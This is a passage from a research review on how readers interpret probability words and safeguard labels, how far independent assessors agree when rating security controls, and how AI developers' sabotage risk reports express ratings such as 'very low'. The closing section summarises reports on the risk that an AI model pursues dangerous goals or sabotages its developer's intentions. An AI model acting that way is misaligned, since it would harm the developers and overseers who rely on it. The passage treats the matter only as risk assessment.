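The link and the hovering did little, partly because many readers ignored them. Only 47% of the people with a link opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. In an earlier climate survey that Wintle and colleagues cite, readers opened the table one time in eight. A company that defines "partial" in an appendix to its risk report should therefore expect most readers to use their own definition.

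The 66% score for brackets understates how well readers understood. Someone who sees "likely (55–80%)" and answers 60–75% has understood the term but scores only 60%, because the measure penalises a narrower range. When Mandel and Irwin rescored the same data without that penalty, agreement rose for every format and the effect of the format stayed the same.

Readers also disagreed more about negative words. Their best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely". This is a problem for safety reports because they usually express good news about a risk in negative words, as in "attackers are unlikely to get past the login check".

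### Whether the word adds anything

If brackets help so much, a writer might drop the word and keep only the numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this on 1,202 Canadians and Americans. The participants first saw NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. They then read an intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, which gave the probability as a word, a range or both. Finally, they estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

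| Measure | Word | Word and range | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates inside NATO's range | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Share of the reader's own range that lay inside NATO's | 40% | 72% | 75% |
| Average distance from the middle of NATO's range | 21 points | 14 points | 15 points |
| Readers whose best estimate was about 50% | 37% | 9% | 6% |

Adding the word to the range made no detectable difference to agreement, and it may do harm in some settings. Mandel and Irwin cite an experiment in which people read about the side effects of a cancer treatment. Some read "common (up to 1 in 10)" and others read only "up to 1 in 10". Both groups overestimated the risk, but those who saw the word overestimated it far more.

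The same experiment tested whether the ranges in the table are worth printing. Of the 601 people who got the forecast in words, about half had seen NATO's full table, and the rest had seen the same words in the same order without numbers. Readers' own ranges overlapped NATO's slightly more with the full table (40% against 33%), but their best estimates were not reliably closer, and seeing the numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in the overlap. This is a small benefit from an idea that Kent and his successors spent decades promoting, especially since readers had looked at the table only moments earlier.

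Someone who reads such reports every week may learn the ranges in an agreed scale, and no participant had that chance. But training has not reliably solved the problem either. Weather forecasters learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, and according to Wintle and colleagues they still vary as much as other people when the context changes.

A reader who sees "likely (55–80%)" may take 55–80% as the assessor's uncertainty about this event, when it is only the definition of "likely". In the earlier example, the chatbot had about a 78% chance of staying within its limit of 30 misuses, but "likely (55–80%)" would suggest that the chance could be as low as 55%. Mandel and Irwin would drop the word and give a range specific to the event, wider when the evidence is weaker. They also cite research in which readers' interpretations of a range varied less when the writer added a best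 estimate, so "78%, and probably between 70% and 85%" would be better than the range alone.

### Scales built from readers' own usage

Small committees set most official scales. Another approach is to ask readers what the words already mean to them and set the boundaries to match. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built scales this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* and tested them on other people.

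To build a scale for intelligence analysis, the researchers asked 34 Canadian analysts how well each probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, matched each of eight phrases. They averaged the answers to draw a curve for each phrase, which peaks at the probability that fits it best. They set the boundary between two neighbouring phrases where the curves cross, because the better-fitting phrase changes at that point. They then tested the scale on 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of the British judgements fell inside the new ranges, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the one that British defence intelligence used at the time.

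Some of that gain comes from how answers were counted. Wider bands contain more answers whether or not the scale communicates better. The British scale also had gaps, such as 10–15% and 50–55%, that together covered a quarter of the range from 0% to 100%, and an answer in a gap could never count as a success. On a shorter list of five phrases, the American scale did about as well as the new one.

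A more serious difficulty is that readers' usage does not always make sense, and matching it is a sensible aim only where it does. In the climate study, Ho and colleagues used answers from over 300 Americans to set ranges for four of the climate panel's phrases, then tested them on British and Australian readers. Between 41% and 50% of these readers' best estimates fell inside the new ranges, depending on the country and the method, compared with 25–27% for the panel's own ranges. But one of the two methods put "likely" at 40–75%, so an author who followed it could call an event "likely" even if it would probably not happen. None of the four phrases meant an even chance, so "likely" and "unlikely" had to share the middle of the scale.

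How muddled that usage is depends heavily on the readers. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked roughly 300 people to give a number for "unlikely" or "likely" in a financial adviser's forecast. The table compares their answers with those from the other experiments.

| Who answered | "Unlikely" | "Likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian analysts (Ho and colleagues) | 31% | 69% |
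| British analysts (Ho and colleagues) | 28% | 74% |
| Public volunteers (Wintle and colleagues) | 29% | 73% |
| Online panel (Collins and Mandel) | 48% | 63% |
| Online panel (Mandel and Irwin), median | about 50% | about 50% |

Some of the volunteers could see the official ranges, which helped their averages a little. Even so, the analysts and volunteers clearly separated the two words, while the online panels hardly did. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, about one in nine of the people who saw only a word gave 50% as their best estimate and as both ends of their range. The researchers suspect that such people do not turn words into quantities. These people scored no worse than others on a test of basic numeracy.

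The wording of that scenario may have made things worse. The analyst forecast that half of the civilians would survive, or that half would die, so readers in the word-only group saw the word "half" but no percentage. That word can't fully explain the result, because the adviser's forecast didn't contain it and the average for "unlikely" was still 48%. Inattention may also have contributed. Survey companies pay panel members to finish questionnaires, whereas Wintle's volunteers had signed up to hear about a research project. A manager who has to sign off a release has more reason to concentrate than either group, so managers would probably do better than the panels did.

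### Words as hidden advice

Suppose one assessor tells a manager that attackers are "unlikely" to get past the login check, and another assessor tells a different manager that there is "a 20% chance" they will. Both assessors may have the same estimate in mind, but "unlikely" draws attention to the attack failing and suggests that no further action is needed, while "a 20% chance" draws attention to the attack succeeding. Psychologists call this property of a phrase its directionality.

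Collins and Mandel studied its effects in two experiments, with 258 and 601 people. Participants imagined asking an adviser about a company's shares. The adviser told some of them that the price was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or had "about a 20% chance" of doing so (25% in the second experiment). The adviser told others that a substantial rise was "likely", or had about a 70% chance (75% in the second). Everyone then learned that they had followed the forecast and found out what the shares did. They rated the adviser's accuracy, the credit or blame the adviser deserved and their own future trust in the adviser. Collins and Mandel combined these ratings into a credibility score.

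The advantage of numbers depended on the outcome. When the adviser had given the price a low chance of rising and it rose anyway, participants found the adviser more credible if the forecast had been a number. The difference was 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second, both large by the usual conventions in psychology. When the price did not rise, participants found the adviser who had said "unlikely" more credible, by 0.80 and 0.46 standard deviations. For high forecasts, the format made no difference, whether or not the price rose.

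The best explanation is that participants were judging implied advice. "Unlikely" implies "don't buy" more clearly than "about a 20% chance" does, so the adviser gets more of the credit if that advice turns out well and more of the blame if it doesn't. In the second experiment, people who read a low forecast in words thought it conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, by 0.46 standard deviations, while people who read it as a number thought the reverse, by 0.48. Collins and Mandel conclude that words also convey advice more clearly than numbers do when probabilities are low, although they write the opposite in one sentence of their results. After allowing for the implied advice, they detected no connection between the forecast's numerical accuracy and the adviser's credibility.

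This should worry anyone who hopes managers will learn over time which assessors to trust. An assessor who gives a 20% chance of a breach has not made a mistake if the breach happens, since one in five breaches given that chance should happen. Judging whether the 20% was a good estimate requires a record of many forecasts, but the participants judged the adviser on a single outcome and on whether the hint had turned out to be right.

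The choice of phrase can also change the decision. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers described the effectiveness of a medical treatment as either "some possibility" or "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. Almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment when they read "some possibility".

Labels for safeguards seem open to the same effect. "Partially addresses misuse" and "does not fully address misuse" could both describe the chatbot's filter, but the first draws attention to the attempts it stops and the second to those it lets through. Nobody seems to have compared these two labels in an experiment. If the effect carries over, an assessor could make a release more or less likely through the choice of label alone. Readers may also add their own bias. Ho and colleagues note that people tend to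 interpret vague phrases in ways that suit the conclusion they expect or prefer, so a product manager three days before a launch may read a vague label as favouring release.

Collins and Mandel recommend giving the forecast in numbers and the advice separately, as a reasoned argument. Similarly, a safety case can use one claim to state how large a risk is and another to state whether it is acceptable.

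### Doing sums with words

A manager who understands each rating may still have to combine several. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on this, with 213, 201, 26 and 343 participants. Each person averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. Some got words such as "likely" and others got single values such as 0.75.

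People given single numbers were more accurate than people given words, and their answers were more consistent with one another. This held for both intelligence analysts and ordinary participants, and calculator use did not fully explain it. Part of the reason seems to be that people given numbers were more likely to work the problem out, while those given words were more likely to guess. The fourth experiment also included ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80", which were no better than words.

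The result for ranges is surprising, given how much they helped people understand a single forecast, but ranges are harder to multiply than they look. Suppose an attack needs four steps, each with a 75% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked. The whole attack then has a 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 chance of succeeding, or about 32%. If each step has a 70–80% chance, the reader has to do the calculation twice and gets 24–41%. If each step is "likely" on the American scale, the answer is anywhere from 9% to 41%, and the reader needs the table to work that out. Many people will see four steps marked "likely" and conclude that the whole attack is likely too.

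A different problem arises when readers combine two opinions about the same event. *Combining Probability Forecasts: 60% and 60% Is 60%, but Likely and Likely Is Very Likely* found that people who hear the same number twice keep to that number, while people who hear the same word twice become more confident.

Either response could be right. If two assessors have read the same test report, the second opinion adds almost nothing and the answer should stay at 60%. If they have independent evidence and both started from even odds, each has found evidence that favours the event by 3 to 2, and multiplying these odds gives 9 to 4, or 69%. But readers seem to choose between the two methods based on the format, which has nothing to do with where the evidence came from. A register in which three departments have each marked the same safeguard "effective" might look very reassuring even if all three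 took their rating from the supplier's brochure.

Single values are therefore best for calculation, but they can also lead a manager to multiply the miss rates of two safeguards that share weaknesses, which would give the wrong answer. It is safer for the assessor to work out the joint miss rate and report that.

### What numbers do to decisions

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments in which national-security professionals given numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, than those given verbal estimates. The experiments tested an objection often made by officials who resist numbers, that precision will mislead decision-makers. National-security professionals are closer to the readers of a risk report than an online panel is.

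This is evidence against the fear that giving decision-makers a number makes them reckless. For the chatbot, openness to more information is useful because the test covered only 20 disguised requests. It is harder to judge whether less appetite for risk is an improvement, since a general shift towards caution leads people to turn down some dangerous releases, which is good, but also some safe ones, which is a waste.

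In the same experiments, using numbers made the professionals more overconfident when they made the estimates themselves, especially those who were worst at estimating. So numbers seem to help the person who reads an estimate but can expose, or worsen, the faults of the person who writes it. Training may correct some of these faults. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national-security officials, reports that two minutes of training significantly improved their estimates. That is very little time compared with a month of testing, though an improvement straight after training may fade.

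Members of the public also react to whether a risk is described in words or numbers. LaCour, Serra and colleagues (2023) gave 3,207 people a choice between two options and varied how the risk was described. Words generally made the risk seem greater than numbers did. The strongest effect came from "realm of possibility" phrases, which the researchers took from real risk warnings. These are presumably phrases that say only that something is possible, much like the "serious possibility" that caused problems for Kent.

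This may be compatible with the professionals' greater caution when they had numbers, because the two experiments covered different questions. A vague word can make a small chance of harm sound larger, and it can also make a gamble sound safer than its odds justify. Both results would make sense if readers take words to mean probabilities nearer the middle of the scale. They would then overrate small risks and underrate large ones, so whether a number made them more cautious would depend on the true probability. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

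### The bottom of the scale

The drift towards the middle matters most for rare disasters. When the phrases were shown without context, Wintle's volunteers gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the 1–5% in ICD 203, and "almost certainly" a lower one than 95–99%. The intelligence analysts in the study by Ho and colleagues were further off. The Canadians' best-fitting number for "remote chance" averaged 23%, slightly higher than their 19% for "very unlikely", although "remote" is at the very bottom of the American scale. The British average was 17%. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 31 points in both groups, so a few very high ones may have pulled the averages up. Even so, the analysts did not agree on whether "remote" is rarer than "very unlikely".

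An AI developer might write "remote" and mean 1 in 10,000. A reader who takes it to mean 10% is wrong by a factor of a thousand, a far larger error than any confusion over "likely" could cause. A numerical range in brackets should help most with such words, and in Wintle's experiment brackets reduced the spread of answers most clearly for the more extreme words. But the most extreme word in that test was "very unlikely", at 5–20%. None of these experiments on interpretation tested whether readers could tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

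A figure such as "1 in 10,000" has a clear definition, but its format may still affect how large the risk feels to readers. Earlier studies suggested that a "1 in X" format makes any risk feel larger. LaCour and colleagues found that the effect wasn't uniform, so a writer can't correct for it just by picking another format. Giving the same small risk in two ways, such as "1 in 10,000 a year, or about a 0.5% chance over 50 years", lets readers check one impression against the other.

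### From forecasts to safeguards

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how officials or managers read risk matrices, safeguard ratings or labels such as "partial". The nearest evidence on matrices is from 2021, when Sutherland and colleagues ran randomised online experiments with members of the public, who did not always understand a matrix better than plain text.

Some of the findings should still apply to descriptions of safeguards. Readers who won't click a link to see what "likely" means probably won't click one for "partial" either. Multiplying numbers is also the same task whether they describe coups or content filters.

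Labels for safeguards are probably harder to interpret than forecasts, though. People who disagree about how high a probability "likely" means at least agree that it is a probability, whereas people reading "partial" may have different quantities in mind. Adding a number in brackets, as in "partial (72%)", gives the amount without saying what it measures, so the assessor has to write "stops 72 of every 100 attempts" instead. This problem didn't arise in the experiments because the sentences named the event.

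Unlike the participants, managers can also ask the assessor what a label means. In a meeting, the assessor can quickly explain that "partial" means the filter does nothing about stolen accounts. Loose wording can therefore be defended inside a small team, but not when the same table goes to a board, a customer or a regulator who has never met the assessor.

The best evidence from a workplace is encouraging but informal. From 2004 to 2011, the head of a Canadian intelligence unit had analysts put a number out of ten beside their probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that staff resisted at first because they thought the numbers would look scientific, but that they got used to the numbers and began to pay more attention to the judgements they were making. The trial had no comparison group, and the person who reported its success had promoted the idea.

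A proper test on safeguards would not be expensive. Researchers could give managers the same facts about a filter in one of three versions: "partially addresses misuse", "partially addresses misuse (72%)" or "stops 72 of 100 attempts a year, so 28 succeed". They would ask how many attempts get through, whether the product meets a limit of 30 successful attempts a year, and whether to release it. Mandel and Irwin found 40% correct answers with words and 69% with numbers. If the difference in this test were as large, about 45 managers for each version would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

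## Do independent assessors give the same rating?

Even if every manager at the chatbot company knows exactly what "significant" means, the word is of little use if one assessor would grade the filter "significant" and another would grade it "partial" from the same test results. The release decision would then depend on who wrote the report, and a product with a lenient assessor would look safer than one with a strict assessor.

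Publishers of control mappings don't always check whether independent assessors agree. *AppSec Core* (2026), which maps secure-development tasks to other standards, relies on one curator's review and acknowledges that nobody has measured agreement between raters.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two assessors give the same label. It can be high by chance when both assessors give most items the same label. Suppose two assessors grade the same 100 safeguards, and each calls 90 of them "partial" and 10 "significant". Even if each assigned those labels at random, they would agree on 82 safeguards on average.

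| | Second assessor: partial | Second assessor: significant |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor: partial | 82 | 8 |
| First assessor: significant | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 safeguards. But if each had handed out those 90 and 10 grades at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

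A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If both assessors had split their grades evenly between the two words, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

The low kappa in this example reflects a real problem, because a manager who wants to know which safeguards are "significant" gets two lists of ten that share only two. But a low kappa doesn't always mean that the assessors were careless. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that kappa falls when one category dominates, which is normal in security work, and that the usual names for its values, from "slight" to "almost perfect", are then unreliable. It is safest to publish the whole table.

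### Grading the same controls twice

The best evidence on whether assessors agree about "partial" comes from Saha and Shukla (2026), in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*. Two security researchers separately read the written policies of two organisations and marked each of 1,007 NIST controls as fully, partially or not covered. Kappa was 0.76 for one organisation and 0.71 for the other. Most disagreements were between "fully" and "partially", typically because a policy stated the main objective but left out who was responsible or how often to review it. The labels describe only the documents, so a control such as access reviews can be marked fully covered even if nobody carries out the reviews.

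Agreement was lower in a study where assessors had to judge how strong each control was. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors scored 15 controls from 0 to 3 in each of two open-source AI projects. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%), for a kappa of 0.41. Only one pair of scores differed by more than one level. Weighted kappas, which penalise small differences less than large ones, were therefore higher, at 0.58 or 0.73 depending on the weights. Anyone who quotes a kappa for an ordered scale should say which kind it is, since the same scores produced all three figures.

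The assessors mostly disagreed about controls that the documentation described but the project's files did not show anyone enforcing. In the widest disagreement, one assessor gave a project 0 for vulnerability scanning and the other gave it 2.

Bhaladhare's (2026) University of Washington master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, used a longer scale, from 0 to 5. Two assessors scored 30 controls at each of three invented companies. They gave the same score in 65 of 90 cases (72.2%) and differed by more than one level in only two.

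That result probably overstates how consistently assessors would apply the scale. Both assessors knew the author and had a document that listed the expected range of scores. The evidence was also synthetic, so it was presumably tidier than a real company's files. Bhaladhare reports no kappa, which would have corrected for chance agreement, and chance agreement would have been considerable. At the company with the strongest evidence, one assessor gave a 4 to 22 of the 30 controls and the other gave a 4 to 16. If each had assigned their scores for that company to the controls at random, they would have agreed on about 46% of the controls.

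One control in the thesis called for a diagram of the system's outside components, and the company supplied a thorough written description instead. Working from the same facts, one assessor gave it a 5 and the other a 3 because they disagreed about whether text could count as a diagram.

In two other cases, concerning privacy and adversarial testing, both assessors gave a 3 to verbal claims without documents because they found the descriptions plausible. Under the scale, such claims should get a 1. Assessors can therefore agree closely because they share a habit, and their ratings would mislead a reader who relied on the published definition.

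Bhaladhare also reports 81.1% agreement between an AI tool and the two assessors, compared with 72.2% between the assessors themselves. The tool had an easier test, because it only had to come within half a point of the assessors' average. If they gave 3 and 4, a 3 or a 4 from the tool counted as agreement.

### Choosing a label and checking one

For relationship labels, agreement seems to depend heavily on whether people have to find the links themselves. Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Your ATs to Ts*, wanted to know which software-security tasks protect against which of the attack techniques in MITRE's catalogue. They tried four routes:

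- following chains of published mappings from one document to the next
- asking a language model about each pair
- comparing the tasks with MITRE's own list of mitigations, using NIST's set relations
- reading reports on three real attacks

The routes produced 4,458 different links, but there was very little agreement between them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.1. The researchers kept the 251 links that at least three routes had found. For an August 2026 update, two researchers separately judged 437 of the other candidates, with a kappa of 0.85.

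The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. Each researcher only had to accept or reject a link that at least two routes had already suggested, whereas a mapper who starts with an empty table has to think of each link before judging it.

In *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (Hayouni, Samuel and Algergawy, 2026), a language model proposed labelled links, such as "enables" or "requires", between scientific concepts, and two experts judged whether each link was valid. They agreed on 90.5% of 274 links (κ = 0.723). Neither expert had to choose the label, so the study doesn't test whether two mappers would independently pick "subset of" over "intersects with".

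The model also wrote a justification for every link. Hayouni and colleagues used a second program to score how well each justification supported its link, and the average scores were almost identical for valid links (0.976) and invalid ones (0.970). NIST requires a rationale with every label. A rationale helps reviewers if a person has thought it through, but a fluent machine-written one may do little to help them spot a bad link.

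Agreement probably also depends on how much the mapper has to infer. In *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) studied links from known software vulnerabilities to attack techniques. A vulnerability record describes a flaw, while a technique describes what an attacker does, so the mapper has to infer the attack. They note that even expert analysts disagree. On 121 vulnerabilities, the best language model they tested found 36% of the techniques experts listed, and 43% of its suggestions were on the experts' lists.

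Agreement was much higher among people who tagged techniques in written reports about cyber threats, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.76 in *CTI2TTP* (2026). The comparison is rough, because these kappas compare people with each other, while the lower agreement was between a model and experts. Still, rating an untested AI filter from its specification is more like the harder task, where agreement was lower.

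### Voicu's test of a machine-made mapping

Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tested a language model as the mapper. The model sorted 20 controls from the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix by whether they act directly on harmful events, keep other controls working, or support decisions.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with one human expert | κ = 0.847 |
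| Agreement with a route through published mappings | 7 of 11 controls, κ = 0.463 |
| Telling apart controls that assess a threat from controls that resist it | 3 of 8 pairs |
| Keeping the same label after a rewording | 79% |

The pairs show how the high agreement with the expert could be misleading. "Test the chatbot for jailbreaks" and "block jailbreaks" use nearly the same words, but only blocking stops an attempt. If someone confused the two in a risk register, it would list protection the company doesn't have.

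With so few controls, the test can reveal a problem but can't measure its size. A standard 95% interval is 35% to 85% for 7 out of 11 and 14% to 69% for 3 out of 8, so the model might tell most such pairs apart. Voicu gives 67% to 92% for the rewordings. The kappa of 0.847 would be consistent with two disagreements in 20 controls, and a third disagreement would lower it to about 0.77.

The 20 to 30 well-chosen controls that Voicu considers enough for a reliable kappa seem too few. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of AI security risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. With 17 risks, the weighted kappa was 0.20 and its 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, or from slightly worse than chance to moderate agreement. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also found that a sample of 30 cases overstated their best model's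 agreement with the experts, which scored 0.465 on the sample but 0.392 on all 121 cases.

A test with one expert also can't show whether a model meets Voicu's own standard, which is to agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. A second figure, κ = 0.924, measures agreement among the expert and three runs of the model, so it mostly reflects agreement between runs of the same model, as with the copies in Barrett and colleagues' panel.

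The weak agreement may come from the published mappings rather than the model. Voicu attributes the four mismatches to ambiguity in those mappings' interpretations of the same control, and chained mappings can be very poor. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined a database that links vulnerabilities to techniques through a chain of official tables. The median labelled vulnerability had eight techniques. One technique, which involves hijacking the path a computer uses to find programs, was attached to 53% of the labelled vulnerabilities, far more than is plausible.

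Voicu co-founded the Enterprise Risk Quantification Institute and so has a professional interest in statistical checks like these, but the post includes the model's failures as well as its successes. Rewording a control and asking again is a simple check that is worth copying regardless of that interest.

### Whether finer scales lower agreement

More grades give assessors more chances to differ. Huang and colleagues published all their scores, so readers can work out how a coarser scale would have affected agreement.

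| Scale | Same grade | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Four grades: 0, 1, 2, 3 | 18 of 30 | 0.41 |
| Two grades: 0 or more than 0 | 23 of 30 | 0.52 |
| Two grades: 0–1 or 2–3 | 25 of 30 | 0.63 |

Assessors agree more when there are only two grades, and more still if 0 and 1 are combined into one grade, because most of the disagreement was over which of those two to give. However, combining them means a manager can no longer tell a missing control from a weak one.

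The number of grades is only part of the explanation, since Bhaladhare's assessors agreed more often with six grades than Huang's did with four. Practice and detailed criteria may matter as much. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people practised on two examples, then used a detailed rubric to rate threats to a payment system for AI agents. Pairs of raters put a threat in the same severity band 92.3% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance, so some of the agreement may come from raters using a few bands for most threats, but it shows that severity ratings needn't vary wildly.

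### Experts who give numbers

Kappa suits categories better than numbers. If one assessor estimates that a filter stops 70% of attempts and another estimates 75%, their answers don't match exactly, but few people would call that a disagreement. Researchers therefore look at the spread of the estimates, which is often wide for AI risks.

In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), participants estimated how effective AI persuasion would be in several dangerous scenarios. Their estimates differed substantially within every scenario, which explained much of why they ranked the scenarios differently. Assessing a safeguard requires the same sort of estimate, of how much one thing changes the chance of another.

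Assessors with the same evidence may still give different probabilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes two small groups of experts whose probabilities differed because they disagreed about what a model's success at hacking exercises implies for writing real malware. Ratings may also depend on who is on the panel. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety concepts were the least worried about catastrophe.

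A published median doesn't show how much the assessors disagreed. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. A median of 1.5% could come from a panel that nearly all said 1.5%, or from one whose estimates ranged from 0.1% to 20%.

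Numbers do make odd answers easier to catch, because a label such as "high" would hide them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, one cybersecurity expert was asked how much AI would increase a risk factor and gave a figure three times lower than the baseline. Another gave the same estimate whether the AI could solve easy tasks or hard ones.

None of these studies collected both grades and numbers from the same experts, so they can't show which produces more agreement. People can also agree on a phrase without agreeing on what it means, as members of Sherman Kent's board did when they approved "a serious possibility" with very different odds in mind.

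### The safeguard or the word

An organisation can find out what its assessors disagree about by asking each one for both a label and the quantity it is based on. Suppose the chatbot company has told its assessors that "significant" starts at around three-quarters of attempts.

| First assessor | Second assessor | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Partial", stops 72 of 100 | "Significant", stops 72 of 100 | The word |
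| "Partial", stops 72 of 100 | "Partial", stops 45 of 100 | The filter |
| "Partial", stops 72 of 100 | "Significant", stops 90 of 100 | The filter, and perhaps the word |

A kappa based on the labels alone would count the middle row as agreement, even though one assessor expects 28 successful misuses and the other expects 55. It would count the top row as disagreement, although the difference in labels doesn't affect the forecast. Defining the boundary exactly would resolve the disagreement in the top row, but the other two rows need more testing.

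New evidence can narrow disagreements about facts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk converged after respondents saw the results of a trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. The respondents also saw one another's forecasts at the same time, so some may just have moved towards the group.

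Other disagreements are about values. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that better evidence could in principle settle who is most exposed to a risk, but who should be held responsible depends partly on how people think blame should be shared. Similarly, assessors who agree on every figure for the chatbot's filter may still give different weight to stolen accounts. Further tests wouldn't resolve that disagreement, so the directors have to decide what the grade should measure.

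Assessors can also agree on every rating and still reach different conclusions if they combine the ratings differently. Huang and colleagues add up their results in an index that runs to 324, where higher is worse. One project, with the same scores for its controls, got 192 under a rule that any one of several linked controls was enough to block an attack, and 324 under a stricter rule that all of them had to be strong. All five projects in the study got 324 under the stricter rule, so the index didn't show any difference between them.

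Most of these research teams settled their disagreements by discussion or with a rule. Huang's assessors took the lower score in ambiguous cases, and Saha and Shukla's reserved "fully covered" for policies that clearly addressed the main elements of a control. Such rules take little effort and probably help. But the assessors who wrote them already know how the disputed cases were settled, so to test a rule, the company would have to give it to two new assessors, with safeguards that nobody has discussed yet.

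## Can decision-makers use the ratings in AI risk reports?

The chatbot's directors could act on a forecast of 28 successful misuses because they had set a limit of 30. AI developers' reports on catastrophic risks tend to express both the forecast and the limit in words. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several such ratings since October 2025, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed many of them. These ratings and reviews show how much a board or a regulator can do with a phrase such as "very low".

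### A rating without a limit

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible". They used "sabotage risk" to mean the risk that the model would act on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe.

The report was practice for a future requirement. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the company would have had to argue in writing, for a more capable model, that it had reduced such risks "to acceptable levels". Bowman and colleagues deliberately did not tie their rating to a threshold. They called their document a risk report instead of a safety case because they were not arguing that the risk had reached a level fixed in advance.

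Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gives almost the same rating, "very low but not negligible". The introduction and overview attach no number to it. Two examples come closest to defining it. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It would consider sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. Anthropic's own use fell between the two. Staff used the model widely, with and without a human operator, and it could do, though not reliably, many tasks that take a specialist hours.

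The examples help a decision-maker by showing that the risk would rise if the company relaxed its reviews, but they don't show by how much.

The same words also describe quantities of different sizes. Based on three claims about the model's goals, none of which it said was sufficient alone, Anthropic called the chance that the model consistently pursues dangerous goals "very low". After taking its safeguards into account, it called the overall risk "very low" too. Suppose the first chance were 2%, and the safeguards would fail to prevent a catastrophe one time in 20. The risk from such goals would then be 0.1%, but both figures would be called "very low". Readers can't work out the real ratio from the text, because the overall rating also covers misbehaviour that appears only in some situations, for which Anthropic thought its case was weaker.

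One of the few scores in the report comes from an earlier Claude model. Anthropic asked it to rate each of the company's training environments from 0 to 100 for how likely the environment was to encourage a model to seek power. None scored above 18, apart from a few that the model failed to grade. These scores are ordered grades from a single automated assessor, so 18 does not mean an 18% risk.

Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* described the risk from its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for previous models. This is more informative than repeating the old rating, because readers learn that the risk rose. But they can't tell whether it rose by 10% or tenfold, since "very low" might cover both.

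### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with its support

METR's verdicts on four of Anthropic's ratings look alike until one reads the reservations.

| Anthropic's report | Risk | Anthropic's rating | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | Agreed, with some significant but non-critical issues |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, but called several subclaims weak |
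| February 2026 | Automated research and development (R&D) | Very low | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| August 2026 | Automated R&D | Low | Agreed, but thought an early warning threshold might already have been crossed |

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR assessed three things separately for each major claim: whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It agreed with 14 of the 16 claims and mostly agreed with the other two. On the main conclusion, it found at least one significant issue with the information and at least one with the reasoning, but thought none of them serious enough to change the result. The separate assessments let readers see that METR accepted the conclusion without endorsing every step of the argument.

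METR was less careful with the rating itself. Its executive summary calls the risk "low" and its detailed assessment calls it "very low", apparently meaning the same thing. Ten months later, the press reported Anthropic's switch from one term to the other.

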